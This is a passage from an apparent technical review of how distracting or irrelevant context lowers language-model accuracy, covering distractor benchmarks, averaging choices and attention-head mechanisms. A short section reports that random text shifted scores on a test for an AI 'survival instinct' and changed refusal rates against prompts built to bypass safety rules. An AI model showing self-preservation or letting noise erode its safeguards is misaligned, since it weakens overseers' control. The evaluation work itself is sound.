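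Amiraz and colleagues reply that they use the score to rank passages for the same question. The model's knowledge should then raise all the scores by a similar amount and leave the ranking unchanged. This is only partly convincing, because passages differ in how much they help a model recall a stored fact, as Calderon and colleagues' storage test showed. A passage that prompts the right answer could therefore rank as more distracting than one that doesn't. Amiraz and colleagues also apply the same cut-offs to every question, calling a passage hard if it scores above 0.8 and weak if it scores below 0.2. A closed-book run would show which high scores might come from memory.

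A high score can also reflect poor instruction-following. Most passages scored near the maximum with Falcon 3 3B because the model often failed to abstain, whatever the passage contained. Average scores are therefore a poor way to compare models, although the passages ranked in a mostly similar order across the seven models tested.

Some hard distractors are also close to misleading passages. The passage about the later *One Piece* dub scored 1.0 for all seven models, and a person who saw only that passage might well give the same date. Amiraz and colleagues removed passages that contained or implied the reference answer, but not those that supported a different answer. Such a passage could count as sufficient under Joren and colleagues' definition, which requires only a plausible answer.

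### A hard distractor beside the gold passage

The score predicts harm in a more realistic test. Amiraz and colleagues gave models questions from Natural Questions with the gold passage, either alone or with one distractor. When there were two passages, they averaged the results over both orders.

| Model | Accuracy with gold only | Change with a weak distractor | Change with a hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
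| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.6% | −3.2 points | −11.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.6% | −0.5 points | −6.7 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.1% | −1.0 points | −5.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 80.9% | −5.4 points | −11.5 points |

Across all seven models, a hard distractor lowered scores by 5.9 to 11.5 points and a weak one by 0.5 to 5.4. The largest model lost the least to hard distractors, but it still lost 5.9 points with the right answer in the prompt. That is more than any model lost to 14 random passages in Mazuryk and colleagues' improved setup, although the two studies used different prompts.

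### Fine-tuning on hard distractors

Amiraz and colleagues also fine-tuned two Llama models on 800 questions, each with five passages. One training set used ordinary search results, another used reranked results, and a third used the most distracting passages from all their methods. Half the examples in the third set included a relevant passage.

The paper's summary reports a gain of up to 7.5% over conventional training. The largest gain was on WebQA, a question set the models hadn't trained on. Llama 3.2 3B scored 49.7% on it after training on hard distractors, compared with 42.1% after training on ordinary search results. Most of the improvement came from questions without a relevant passage, where accuracy rose from 20.7% to 35.0%.

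It isn't clear that the harder distractors caused this. The hard training set also gave the model more practice at answering from memory, which is usually its only option when no passage is relevant. Half of that set's examples lacked a relevant passage. With ordinary search results, the share was roughly a fifth, judging by scores on test questions built the same way. Li and colleagues had found that such examples teach a model to ignore its passages. A fairer comparison would give every training set the same share of examples without a relevant passage.

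The test questions also favoured the method, because a third of them came with deliberately hard distractors. On the third with ordinary search results, models trained on hard distractors did worse in six of eight comparisons than models trained on ordinary results. For example, Llama 3.1 8B scored 51.8% on Natural Questions after training on hard distractors and 54.9% after training on ordinary results. The method looks most useful for systems whose searches often fail badly.

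### The position of the gold passage

The harm from distractors also depends on where the gold passage is. In Cuconasu and colleagues' test with 18 related passages, Llama 2 scored 37.8% when the gold passage came directly before the question, 23.5% when it was farthest from the question and 18.0% when it was in the middle. Gu and colleagues later found a similar pattern with nanochat.

Liu, Lin and colleagues had made this weakness widely known in their 2023 paper *Lost in the Middle*. They found that GPT-3.5-Turbo could fall below its closed-book accuracy, making the no-context gap negative, when the answer was in the middle of a long list of passages. In Cuconasu and colleagues' test, MPT also scored lower with passages than without them, at 10.0% with the gold passage among eight related ones and 12.1% with no passages, though the restrictive prompt probably lowered its score with passages.

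### The proportion of hard distractors

*The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) tested whether each additional distractor in a long prompt does about the same harm. It kept the prompt length fixed and varied the contents. Every prompt contained the gold passage. The rest was a mixture of hard distractors, which were related search results without the answer, and easy filler, which repeated simple sentences about the grass and the sky. The table shows accuracy on 200 questions from Natural Questions with prompts of 128,000 tokens.

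| Model | No hard distractors | 10% hard | All hard | Share of the loss in the first 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.0% | 45.5% | 32.5% | 63% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 91.5% | 84.5% | 77.5% | 50% |

If every distractor did equal harm, the last column would show 10%. (The paper's text attributes the 58% to Qwen2.5 7B, but its full results show that the figure belongs to Llama.)

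Gao and colleagues explain the curve through attention, the mechanism by which a model weights earlier tokens when it produces the next one. The weights add up to 1, so the gold passage competes with everything else in the prompt. They express its share as:

attention on the gold passage = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)a + pb + c)

Here p is the proportion of distractor text that is hard, a is the competition from the distractor text if it were all easy, b is the competition if it were all hard, and c is the competition from the rest of the prompt. In the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that find relevant text, a hard token attracted about 340 times as much attention as an easy one, so b is about 340a.

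When none of the distractor text is hard, its competition with the gold passage is a. When 10% is hard, the competition is 0.9a + 0.1 × 340a = 34.9a, and the hard text contributes 97% of it. At 100%, it is 340a. The first 10% of hard text therefore multiplies the competition by about 35, while raising the share from 10% to 100% multiplies it by only about another 10. Attention on the gold passage shrinks as the competition grows, so nearly all of the loss in attention comes from the first 10%.

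This explains the shape of the curve better than the size of the drop in accuracy. At 1% hard distractors, the difference in attention was even larger, and the formula implies that the gold passage lost more than 90% of its attention. Yet Llama's accuracy fell only from 87.0% to 85.5%. A model can evidently find an answer with a small share of its attention, so the formula can't predict accuracy directly.

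The number of hard distractors may be more informative than their proportion. At 100–150 tokens per passage, a prompt of 128,000 tokens holds about 1,000 passages, so 10% is about 100 hard distractors. Gao and colleagues' results for shorter prompts allow a rough comparison for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Hard distractors (approximate) | 128,000-token prompt, the rest filler | Shorter prompt with only hard distractors |
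|---|---|---|
| 30 | 78.0% | 82.5% |
| 100–130 | 72.5% | 75.5% |
| 200–250 | 70.5% | 73.5% |

Accuracy is similar across each row, even though the proportion of hard distractors varies widely. This is consistent with the formula, in which the competition from hard text depends on how much of it there is. Many RAG systems retrieve far fewer than 100 passages, so their whole range may fall within the steep first part of the curve. The harm from the first few hard distractors also varies. About ten of them lowered Llama's accuracy by 1.5 points on Natural Questions, which could be chance with 200 questions, but lowered Qwen2.5 7B's by 18 points on TriviaQA.

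Random passages lowered accuracy at this length. With no hard distractors, Qwen2.5 7B scored 68.0% on Natural Questions with repeated sentences and 44.5% with random Wikipedia passages. Llama's score dropped from 87.0% to 82.5%.

Gao and colleagues also tested filtering by starting with about 131,000 tokens and removing either hard distractors or random passages in steps. Down to 47,000 tokens, both methods raised accuracy by about the same amount, so most of the gain seems to have come from shortening the prompt. Removing hard distractors was clearly better only at 27,000 tokens, when almost none were left. Filtering out half of the bad results may therefore do little beyond shortening the prompt, and it is better to keep them out in the first place.

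### Number and similarity

Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, varied the number of distractors and their similarity to the target separately. (This is a different Gupta from the one who shuffled exam options.) Their benchmark, CogLoadBench, includes reasoning chains in which one made-up substance turns into another over five steps. The model has to name the first substance in one particular chain and ignore the others. A second task gives examples of a rule for changing short codes and asks the model to apply it. (The benchmark also has mathematics problems; the next section covers distractors in mathematics.)

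Adding distractors did much more harm on the codes than on the chains. On the chains, five open models averaged 93.3% with no distractors, 93.8% with nine and 78.6% with 49. On the codes, their average fell from 75.5% with none to 41.9% with nine.

Similarity even helped on the chains. With nine distractors, accuracy was 97.8% when the other chains came from the same field and 93.8% when they came from a different one. Gupta and colleagues point out that the question names a substance that appears only in the right chain, so a similar subject causes little confusion. A distractor seems to do most harm when it competes with the right passage on the specific detail that identifies the answer, as the second *One Piece* date did.

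On the codes, similar distractors cut accuracy from 52.3% to 21.0%, but this result is hard to trust because the question may have had no single right answer. The similar distractors covered the same subject as the target but followed a different rule, and the printed prompt doesn't mark which examples the model should follow. Guessing among the three possible rules would have scored about 33%.

Gupta and colleagues tested models on real documents instead of made-up rules. They asked four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, questions about legal contracts and scientific papers, and scored how closely each answer matched the reference. For the contract questions, adding random text from other contracts lowered the average score from 74.4 to 47.5. For the paper questions, adding six random papers to the right one lowered the average from 45.7 to 23.7. Similar documents lowered scores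 further, by an amount that varied between the two datasets.

These losses are far larger than those that 14 random passages caused in Mazuryk and colleagues' test. A whole paper is much longer than a 100-word passage, and another contract or paper is likely to contain the same kinds of detail as the right one. A random document from a specialised collection can therefore be a hard distractor, which matters to a law firm or laboratory that searches only its own files.

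## Irrelevant material in reasoning tasks: two benchmarks with different results

Distractors can also affect tasks that depend more on reasoning than on facts. A school mathematics problem, for example, states everything needed to solve it, so a model that can do the arithmetic should get the same answer even if someone adds irrelevant text.

Tests of this kind start from a clean prompt, which contains only the material the task needs. The drop from the clean score measures how added text affects a model that already has everything it needs. Because the clean prompt supplies this material, the clean score is not usually a closed-book score, and the drop is not a no-context gap.

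The results of two 2026 benchmarks seem to conflict on the size of this drop. NoisyBench reports losses of up to 80%, while *The Illusion of Robustness* found that the average accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 changed by less than one point.

### One extra sentence in a mathematics problem

*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GSM-IC, an early test of this kind built from 100 school mathematics problems. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, Claire will be 20 in two years, and the model has to work out Jessica's age (24). The altered version adds a comparison between the ages of Jessica and Claire's father twenty years ago, which does not affect the answer.

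When it wrote out its steps, Codex, an OpenAI model, solved 95.0% of the original problems but only 72.4% of the versions with an added sentence. It solved 63.1% when the added sentence was on the same topic as the problem and 80.7% when it was on another topic. Similarly, related passages did more harm than random ones in factual questions.

Some of the drop may come from how the researchers chose the problems. They kept only those that at least one of their prompting methods had solved, and a few of those successes were probably lucky. Any change to the wording would then lower the score a little.

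Shi and colleagues also report that, even with the best of their basic prompts, Codex solved only 18% of the problems with every one of the sentences they added. This standard is strict because each problem had about 40 versions. A model that solved 98% of versions, with errors scattered at random, would solve all 40 versions of only 45% of the problems.

Sampling 20 solutions and taking the most common answer raised Codex's accuracy from 72.4% to 88.1%. Telling Codex to feel free to ignore irrelevant information raised its accuracy to 77.8%. At least one of the 20 solutions was right for 99.7% of the altered problems, so the irrelevant sentence usually made a correct solution less likely but still possible.

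In a more controlled test, *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that irrelevant text affected both the steps a model chose and its arithmetic.

### NoisyBench's results by task and type of noise

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, introduced NoisyBench in January 2026. (This is a different Lee from the one who compared instruction tuning with and without passages.) It covers 11 datasets, and each of its 2,766 questions comes in four versions:

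- The clean version has no added text.
- The random-document version adds documents on unrelated subjects.
- The random-chat version adds unrelated conversations between users and a chatbot.
- The hard-distractor version adds text that resembles the question but is not supposed to help. The question-answering datasets already had such text, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote it for the others.

The added text comes before the question and is usually more than 12,000 tokens long. All seven models reason at length before answering, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. The table shows the unweighted average of their published scores.

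| Task | Clean | Random documents | Random chats | Hard distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering from passages (3 datasets) | 69.3% | 61.7% | 61.9% | 40.0% |
| Reasoning in science, mathematics and logic (3) | 62.6% | 53.3% | 54.6% | 49.8% |
| Alignment (3) | 84.9% | 72.9% | 68.0% | 66.7% |
| Tool use in customer service (2) | 51.5% | 41.0% | 35.4% | 29.0% |

Hard distractors lowered scores most in question answering. On Musique, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 87.3% to 37.4%. Some models lost less on competition mathematics, with drops of 4.5 points for Gemini and 3.0 for gpt-oss-120b, but DeepSeek-R1 fell from 76.0% to 41.4%.

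Unrelated chats were especially harmful in tool use. Gemini's score on the retail task dropped from 74.8% to 40.0% with chats, but only to 70.4% with random documents. This may be because old conversations contain requests that a customer-service system could confuse with the current one.

The exact figures deserve some caution because the paper gives conflicting scores for what appear to be the same models under the same conditions. With hard distractors, Qwen3-30B scores 28.0% on MultihopRAG in the main results but 61.0% as the untrained baseline in a later comparison. With random documents, Qwen3-4B scores 54.0% on BBQ, a test of social bias, in one place and 91.0% in the other. Lee and colleagues don't explain the differences. Another part of the setup, such as the prompt or the response length limit, may have affected these scores as much as the distractors did.

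### How the choice of mean produces an 80% loss

The summary of the paper reports a drop of up to 80% in "state-of-the-art models", and *Lost in the Noise* kept that claim in its version for the 2026 ICLR conference. But the 80.6% loss belongs to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model with the lowest clean average of the seven. It also depends on how Lee and colleagues averaged the 11 scores. They used the harmonic mean:

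harmonic mean = 11 / (1/score 1 + 1/score 2 + … + 1/score 11)

The harmonic mean divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals, so one score near zero can pull down the whole average. With hard distractors, the small model scored 0.8% on the retail task, which adds 1/0.8 = 1.25 to the sum, while the other ten scores together add only 0.49. The harmonic mean is therefore 11/1.74 = 6.3%, although the model scored at least 20% on eight of the eleven datasets.

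The arithmetic mean gives every dataset the same weight. The table shows both averages for five of the models, with and without hard distractors.

| Model | Harmonic mean | Loss | Arithmetic mean | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 → 6.3 | 80.6% | 48.5 → 26.8 | 45% |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.4 → 32.7 | 43.9% | 62.7 → 40.3 | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 → 48.0 | 38.3% | 80.2 → 57.0 | 29% |
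| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.4 → 47.6 | 34.2% | 75.8 → 57.1 | 25% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 → 50.2 | 30.3% | 75.4 → 59.8 | 21% |

The 80.6% is also sensitive to the small model's score on the retail task. If that score had been 1.7%, as it was with random documents, the model's harmonic loss would have been 69%. The same sensitivity inflates its loss with random documents, which is 64.2% by the harmonic mean but 25% by the arithmetic mean.

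A harmonic mean makes sense for a system that must do every task reasonably well. But a reader who sees "80%" will probably assume, wrongly, that the model lost four fifths of its right answers. Hard distractors still caused a large drop, reducing these models' average scores by between a fifth and almost half.

### The claim that random text causes misalignment

Lee and colleagues also conclude that random text is enough to make models misaligned. Their main evidence comes from the BBQ benchmark. In one BBQ question, a lawyer and a bartender discuss how they ended up in their jobs, and the model has to say who did very well in high school. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and choosing the lawyer suggests that the model relied on a stereotype.

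They cite drops on this test from 94.0% to 60.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 93.0% to 33.7% for DeepSeek-R1, but both lower figures come from the hard-distractor results. The two models scored 90.0% and 87.0% with random documents, and 84.0% and 85.0% with random chats.

Even the larger drops may not show bias. In one BBQ question, the only information given is that Noor Al-Mutairi and Miguel Aguilar refused to sign a permission slip, and the model must say who strictly obeys their husband. The hard distractor added stories about both people. The model chose Noor, and its reasoning mentions a story in which she listened to her husband and accepted his view. The answer is poor, but the model based it on evidence in the prompt, so the distractor was not really irrelevant. In another printed example, the model's reasoning mentions an instruction that each document argues for one of the options,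 which would encourage the model to look for an answer in the stories.

Another alignment test, which looks for signs of a survival instinct, provides better evidence. Random documents lowered gpt-oss-120b's score from 84.7% to 49.5%, and random chats lowered Gemini's from 84.4% to 53.7%. Random text can therefore change how models answer alignment questions, but the tool-use scores fell by similar amounts, so general confusion could explain the drops.

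The results on safety rules were also mixed. With prompts designed to get around those rules, random documents raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusal rate from 38.1% to 49.0% but lowered gpt-oss-120b's from 82.3% to 75.9%. These results don't support the general claim that random text bypasses a model's safeguards.

### Whether longer reasoning makes things worse

Lee and colleagues studied the effect of longer reasoning by generating five answers to each question, sorting them by length and comparing their accuracy. With clean prompts, longer answers were more accurate on Musique and the retail task and less accurate on BBQ and a set of logic puzzles. With hard distractors, longer answers were less accurate on every dataset tested.

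They conclude that more reasoning can lower accuracy when the prompt contains distractors. The five answers were to the same question, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the pattern. But a model may write more because it has already made a mistake, in which case the error causes the extra length.

One of their examples shows how this can happen. The question asks for the highest city in the state where Dell ranks sixth by revenue. The model correctly identified the state as Texas, then went through documents about Tennessee, Lake Superior and a mountain in Nevada. It considered Fort Davis, the right answer, but chose Austin. The response is long because the model kept checking useless documents, and nothing in it shows that a shorter one would have been correct.

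A better test varies how much the model reasons. *SealQA* did this on questions with noisy search results and found no reliable gains from extra reasoning in GPT-5 or OpenAI's o-series models. Accuracy often levelled off or declined early. This supports the more modest conclusion that extra reasoning does not reliably make up for bad search results.

### A reward for using relevant evidence

Lee and colleagues also tried to train models to handle distractors. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a model for a correct final answer, but that reward is the same whether the model used the supplied evidence, remembered the answer or guessed. Their method, called Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE), adds a reward for finding the evidence:

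1. Give the model a training question with distractors, a hint, both or neither. A hint is a short text with useful background that doesn't state the answer.
2. Have the model generate several responses, marking any helpful information it has copied or paraphrased.
3. Have another language model check the final answer and compare the marked information with the reference text.
4. Adjust the weights so that responses with higher rewards than the others become more likely.

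RARE had a higher average than rewarding only the final answer in all nine combinations of three models and the three types of noise. Its advantage was modest, at 0.3 to 3.7 points by the arithmetic mean.

The published percentages make the improvement look much bigger. For the small Llama model with hard distractors, the paper reports a gain of 306% over no training, based on a harmonic mean that rises from 6.3 to 25.6. The arithmetic mean rises 58%, from 26.8 to 42.4. For Qwen3-4B with random documents, the paper reports an average of 55.5 after RARE, a gain of 55.4%. But the 11 scores printed beside that average have a harmonic mean of 44.6, which would be a gain of 25%.

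The choice of mean reverses one result about supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy example answers. Lee and colleagues report that fine-tuning made the small Llama model 23% worse with random documents. But the model's arithmetic mean rose from 36.2 to 41.3, because higher scores on science and alignment questions outweighed a drop on the retail task from 1.7% to 1.1%. For the two Qwen models, fine-tuning lowered both means.

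It is also unclear whether RARE works only by teaching models to find evidence. In one published answer to a physics question, the text marked as a "reference" is the model's own calculation. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning to write out useful facts, which could help even when the prompt contains no evidence.

### Stable averages and changing answers

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, used text that could hardly contain a clue. In July 2026 they reported tests of eight models with about 10,000 tokens of made-up words, such as "grfogdm" and "cfkywa", in front of each question. They took up to 500 questions from each of four datasets:

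- MMLU-Pro contains multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects.
- GPQA contains difficult multiple-choice science questions.
- Humanity's Last Exam contains very hard questions from specialist fields.
- SimpleQA Verified contains the short factual questions described earlier.

In the main test, models either answered without reasoning first or used their lowest reasoning setting. Each model answered every question 20 times without added text and 20 times with it, twice for each of ten sets of made-up words.

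GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any dataset. But averages can hide gains and losses that cancel, as the no-context gap does, so Zhang and colleagues also calculated the change for each question. If a model answers a question correctly in 18 of 20 clean runs and in 12 of 20 runs with made-up words, the change is −30 points. Their instability score is the average size of these changes, ignoring the sign:

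instability = (|change 1| + |change 2| + … + |change N|) / N

They also averaged the losses on the 10% of questions where the model lost most. The table shows both measures for five models, corrected for chance as described in the next part.

| Model and dataset | Clean accuracy | Average change | Instability | Loss on the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
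| GPT-5.4, MMLU-Pro | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| Mistral Large 3, MMLU-Pro | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPQA | 57.2% | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |
| GPT-5.5, SimpleQA Verified | 50.0% | −0.9 | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, SimpleQA Verified | 41.8% | −5.9 | 6.9 | 27.4 |

Some models' averages changed. Made-up words raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy on GPQA by 8.5 points and lowered DeepSeek-V4-Pro's on SimpleQA Verified by 5.9 points. The DeepSeek result is a true no-context gap, because the clean prompt for a factual question is also a closed-book prompt.

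Adding made-up words to the prompt corrected some answers to simple questions and made others wrong. When asked which vowel in a list lacks a vertical line of symmetry, GPT-5.4 chose Z, which isn't a vowel, but it correctly chose E once the words were added. For 22 / 2 + 9, it answered 20 without the added words and 19 with them. They also changed its answer from Liverpool, which was correct, to Napoli when it was asked which team came second in a Champions League group.

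Zhang and colleagues call these changes prediction flips, but they don't report a simple flip rate. Their instability score and average change allow a rough estimate, because one is the total of gains and losses and the other is the difference between them:

losses = (instability − average change) / 2

For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, this gives losses of (2.4 − 0.3)/2, or about 1.1 points, and gains of about 1.4. On 1,000 questions, the model would lose about 11 right answers and gain about 14 with the extra text. The same calculation for GPT-5.4 gives about 34 lost and 13 gained. These are small shares of the total, but one wrong step can matter a lot when a system acts on its answers.

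### Separating the effect of context from chance

Some answers would have changed even without the extra text, as they did when Ning and Li sent a DeepSeek model identical prompts twice. Averaging over 20 runs reduces this variation but doesn't remove it. For a question that a model gets right half the time, two sets of 20 runs with the same prompt will differ in accuracy by about 12.5 percentage points on average. These random gains and losses cancel in the average change but add up in the instability score, which counts both as positive.

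Zhang and colleagues measured how much instability chance alone would produce:

1. Take the 20 results from the clean prompt for each question.
2. Draw new sets of results from them at random, and treat some as "clean" and others as "with added text".
3. Calculate the instability score from these imitation results.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and subtract the average from the score in the real experiment.

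GPT-5.5's raw instability on MMLU-Pro was 4.6 points. Repeated runs of the unchanged prompt would have produced 2.2 of those points, which leaves 2.4 as the effect of the made-up words. Without this control, the effect would have looked almost twice as large.

The worst 10% of questions need the same care, because a list of the biggest losses will always include questions where the model was unlucky. The researchers therefore also picked the worst questions using half the runs and measured the loss on the other half, since bad luck in the first half shouldn't carry over to the second. On MMLU-Pro, the loss was still 12.0 points for GPT-5.5 (95% interval 5.8 to 18.4) and 29.0 for GPT-5.4 (19.9 to 38.1).

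The changes were also repeatable within a model. GPT-5.4's changes in one half of the MMLU-Pro runs correlated at 0.73 with those in the other half. Across models, however, the average correlation was about zero, so a developer can't simply remove a fixed list of fragile questions. Models were somewhat more likely to change answers they had been unsure of, but their uncertainty didn't predict whether the change would help or hurt.

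NoisyBench has no comparable control. Its average drops are too large to be chance, but we can't tell from them how many individual answers would have changed without the noise. This matters most in tool use, where one random choice can affect every later step. Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 79.5% on a version of the airline task that NoisyBench also uses, and 0.829 for consistency of outcomes across runs.

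### Why the two benchmarks differ

The two studies have one model and one dataset in common, gpt-oss-120b on GPQA. The results there are closer than the headlines suggest.

| Study and added text | Clean | With added text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, made-up words | 63.4% | 61.3% | −2.1 points |
| Lee and colleagues, random documents | 78.2% | 75.3% | −2.9 points |
| Lee and colleagues, hard distractors | 78.2% | 73.2% | −5.0 points |
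| Lee and colleagues, random chats | 78.2% | 65.9% | −12.3 points |

The clean scores differ because NoisyBench used the highest reasoning setting and a different scoring method. Even so, made-up words and random documents had similar effects. With about 200 questions, losses of two or three points could be mostly due to chance.

Much of the disagreement therefore probably comes from the type of added text. Hard distractors resemble the question and may contain a wrong answer, while made-up words don't suggest one. Zhang and colleagues also gave GPT-5.4 random web pages and earlier rounds of questions and answers. The earlier rounds caused the most instability, perhaps because they had the same format as the test. This fits the large effect of random chats in NoisyBench. Zhang and colleagues didn't test hard distractors.

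The tasks matter too. Most of NoisyBench's largest drops were in tool use and in questions that require finding several facts in long documents. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, each question was short and came last, after the made-up words.

Model age can't fully explain the different results. NoisyBench tested models from 2025, and newer models are sometimes more stable. GPT-5.5, for example, was more stable than GPT-5.4 on three of the four datasets. But GPT-4.1, also from 2025, had average changes of no more than 0.9 points with made-up words, while the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite sometimes changed by much more.

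The scoring method can make a loss of accuracy look smaller or larger. For most datasets, NoisyBench used pass@k, which counts a question as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. If a model's chance of success falls from 50% to 40%, its score with eight attempts falls only from 99.6% to 98.3%. For tool use, NoisyBench used pass^k, which requires every attempt to succeed. With four attempts, a fall from 90% to 80% per attempt lowers the score from 66% to 41%. Zhang and colleagues averaged accuracy over all runs, which avoids both effects.

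The benchmarks also differ in the amount of reasoning, but this seems unlikely to explain why NoisyBench found larger losses. Reasoning made models more stable against made-up words. When GPT-4.1 wrote out its steps, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its loss on the worst 10% fell from 19.7 to 6.4. Working through a problem can correct an arithmetic error, but it may also give a model more chances to use a false clue from a hard distractor.

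To decide between these explanations, researchers could give the same models the same questions with made-up words, random documents, unrelated chats or hard distractors, all of equal length. The models should include GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the questions should include tool-use tasks. Each model would answer every question 20 times in each condition and 20 times with the clean prompt, and the score would be average accuracy per run.

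If GPT-5.5's accuracy held steady with made-up words but fell sharply with hard distractors, the type of text would be the main cause of the different results. If its accuracy fell far less than Gemini 2.5 Pro's on identical prompts, differences between the models would also matter. Researchers would first have to check that each hard distractor leaves the right answer unchanged, and the story about Noor and her husband arguably changed it.

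## How irrelevant text changes the computation inside a model

The experiments so far compare a model's answers, so they can show that irrelevant text does harm but not how. To study how, researchers can use an open-weight model, which anyone can download. They can record the numbers the model calculates on the way to an answer, change some of them and see whether the answer changes.

### Attention heads, the residual stream and logits

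A language model turns each token of its prompt into a vector and passes the vectors through a few dozen layers. Each layer adds to every vector, and researchers call the running total the residual stream.

Attention heads and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) do the adding. Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones, while MLPs work on one token at a time and add information associated with it. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes a simple case in GPT-2 small, where two heads carry a country's name to the end of the prompt. One of these heads can also convert some countries' names into the names of their capitals.

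At the last token, the model converts the running total into a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The logits then determine the probabilities:

p(token) = e^(its logit) / (sum of e^(logit) over all tokens)

Only the differences between logits matter. If every logit falls by 2, the probabilities stay the same.

### "The capital of Germany is"

*The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, November 2026) traces what happens to the answer "Berlin" when other text comes before "The capital of Germany is".

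| Text added | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
| "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
| "Calculator." | −0.2 |
| "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
| "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | −2.3 |
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |

Suppose "Berlin" starts with a probability of 60%, or odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If all the other logits stay fixed, lowering its logit by 2.3 multiplies those odds by e^−2.3, or about 0.1. The odds fall to 0.15 and the probability to about 13%. The longer sentence about computers lowers the logit for "Berlin" almost as much as the false sentence does, although the false sentence also suggests a rival answer.

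However, this is a single example, and other logits usually change too. The next table shows the average change, over many facts, in the right answer's logit and in its lead over the strongest rival. The lead is a better guide to whether the answer will change. The short texts are single sentences, and the long ones are Wikipedia paragraphs of about 100 tokens.

| Model | Short text: logit | Short text: lead | Long text: logit | Long text: lead |
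|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.45 | −0.28 | −1.88 | −1.20 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.71 | −0.11 | −1.57 | −0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.52 | +0.33 | −0.48 | −0.79 |
| Pythia 6.9B | −0.53 | −0.53 | −1.23 | −0.90 |
| GPT-2 XL | −0.38 | −0.32 | −1.72 | −1.26 |

With a short text, the scores of Llama's right answers fell by 1.45 but their lead shrank by only 0.28, so the scores of competing answers must have fallen nearly as much. Short irrelevant sentences helped Qwen slightly, but long paragraphs reduced the lead in all five models. Gold passages also had a smaller effect than in the Berlin example, adding 0.5 to 1.0 on average instead of 4.8.

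### What happens to the information about Germany

Kukreja and colleagues found no evidence for one possible explanation, that the sentence about computers disrupts what the model has stored about Germany. The MLPs added about as much Germany-related information with the irrelevant sentence as without it. They also added words associated with computing for "Computers".

Certain attention heads then copy words from the irrelevant sentence to the last token, where the model produces its answer. To test this, the researchers swapped the information at one source word while keeping the attention weights fixed, and the heads' output moved towards the new word.

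This copying was partly independent of induction, a related and already known behaviour in which a model that has seen "A B" predicts "B" when "A" appears again. When the earlier "A" was missing, the copying heads kept 7–26% of their effect, while heads chosen for induction kept at most 4%.

But copying doesn't seem to be the main reason "Berlin" loses support. Stopping eight copying heads from reading the irrelevant text changed the right answer's logit by about 0.1 at most. The heads that find the answer in a gold passage weren't the cause either, because they gave only about 1% of their attention to unrelated text.

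### How the researchers found the intrusion heads

Kukreja and colleagues therefore searched for heads that paid attention to the irrelevant text and also contributed less to the right answer than they did without it. They gave every head a score:

intrusion score = average of (attention to the irrelevant text × fall in the head's direct contribution to the right answer's logit)

If the contribution rises, the fall counts as zero. For example, a head that gives 40% of its attention to the irrelevant text and whose contribution to "Berlin" falls from 0.5 to 0.2 scores 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 on that question. A head that copies "Computers" but contributes as much to "Berlin" as before scores zero. The researchers called the highest-scoring heads intrusion heads and tested them on questions they had not used in the search.

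These heads also promoted words from the irrelevant text, which is a separate finding, since the score did not measure this. The loss came from the part of their output that draws on the question, which now gave the answer less support. The part drawn from the irrelevant text had almost no direct effect on "Berlin".

In GPT-2 XL and Qwen, the irrelevant text takes attention away from the question, much as hard distractors took it from the gold passage in Gao and colleagues' account. The words expressing the relation ("capital of") lost about 9 points of attention. In Llama, however, almost all the attention that went to the irrelevant text came from the marker at the start of the prompt, and the question lost very little. The heads seem to contribute less partly because the state at the last token has changed.

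These heads supported the right answer less when irrelevant text came before the question, but much of that drop disappeared when the comparison was with neutral filler of the same length instead of no text. Part of the drop may therefore come from having any text before the question, relevant or not, which limits how much these heads explain.

The researchers also replaced the output of the top twenty heads with what those heads produced without the irrelevant text. This restored only 18–24% of the lost logit in Llama and Mistral, though replacing random heads restored far less. It restored more in Pythia (32–58%) and GPT-2 XL (32–93%).

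### Masking ten heads

In a practical test, Kukreja and colleagues stopped about ten intrusion heads, roughly 1% of the total, from reading the context when the model produces its next token. They excluded heads important for finding answers in gold passages. They chose the heads once for each model, using simple facts, and kept the same ones for four harder tasks.

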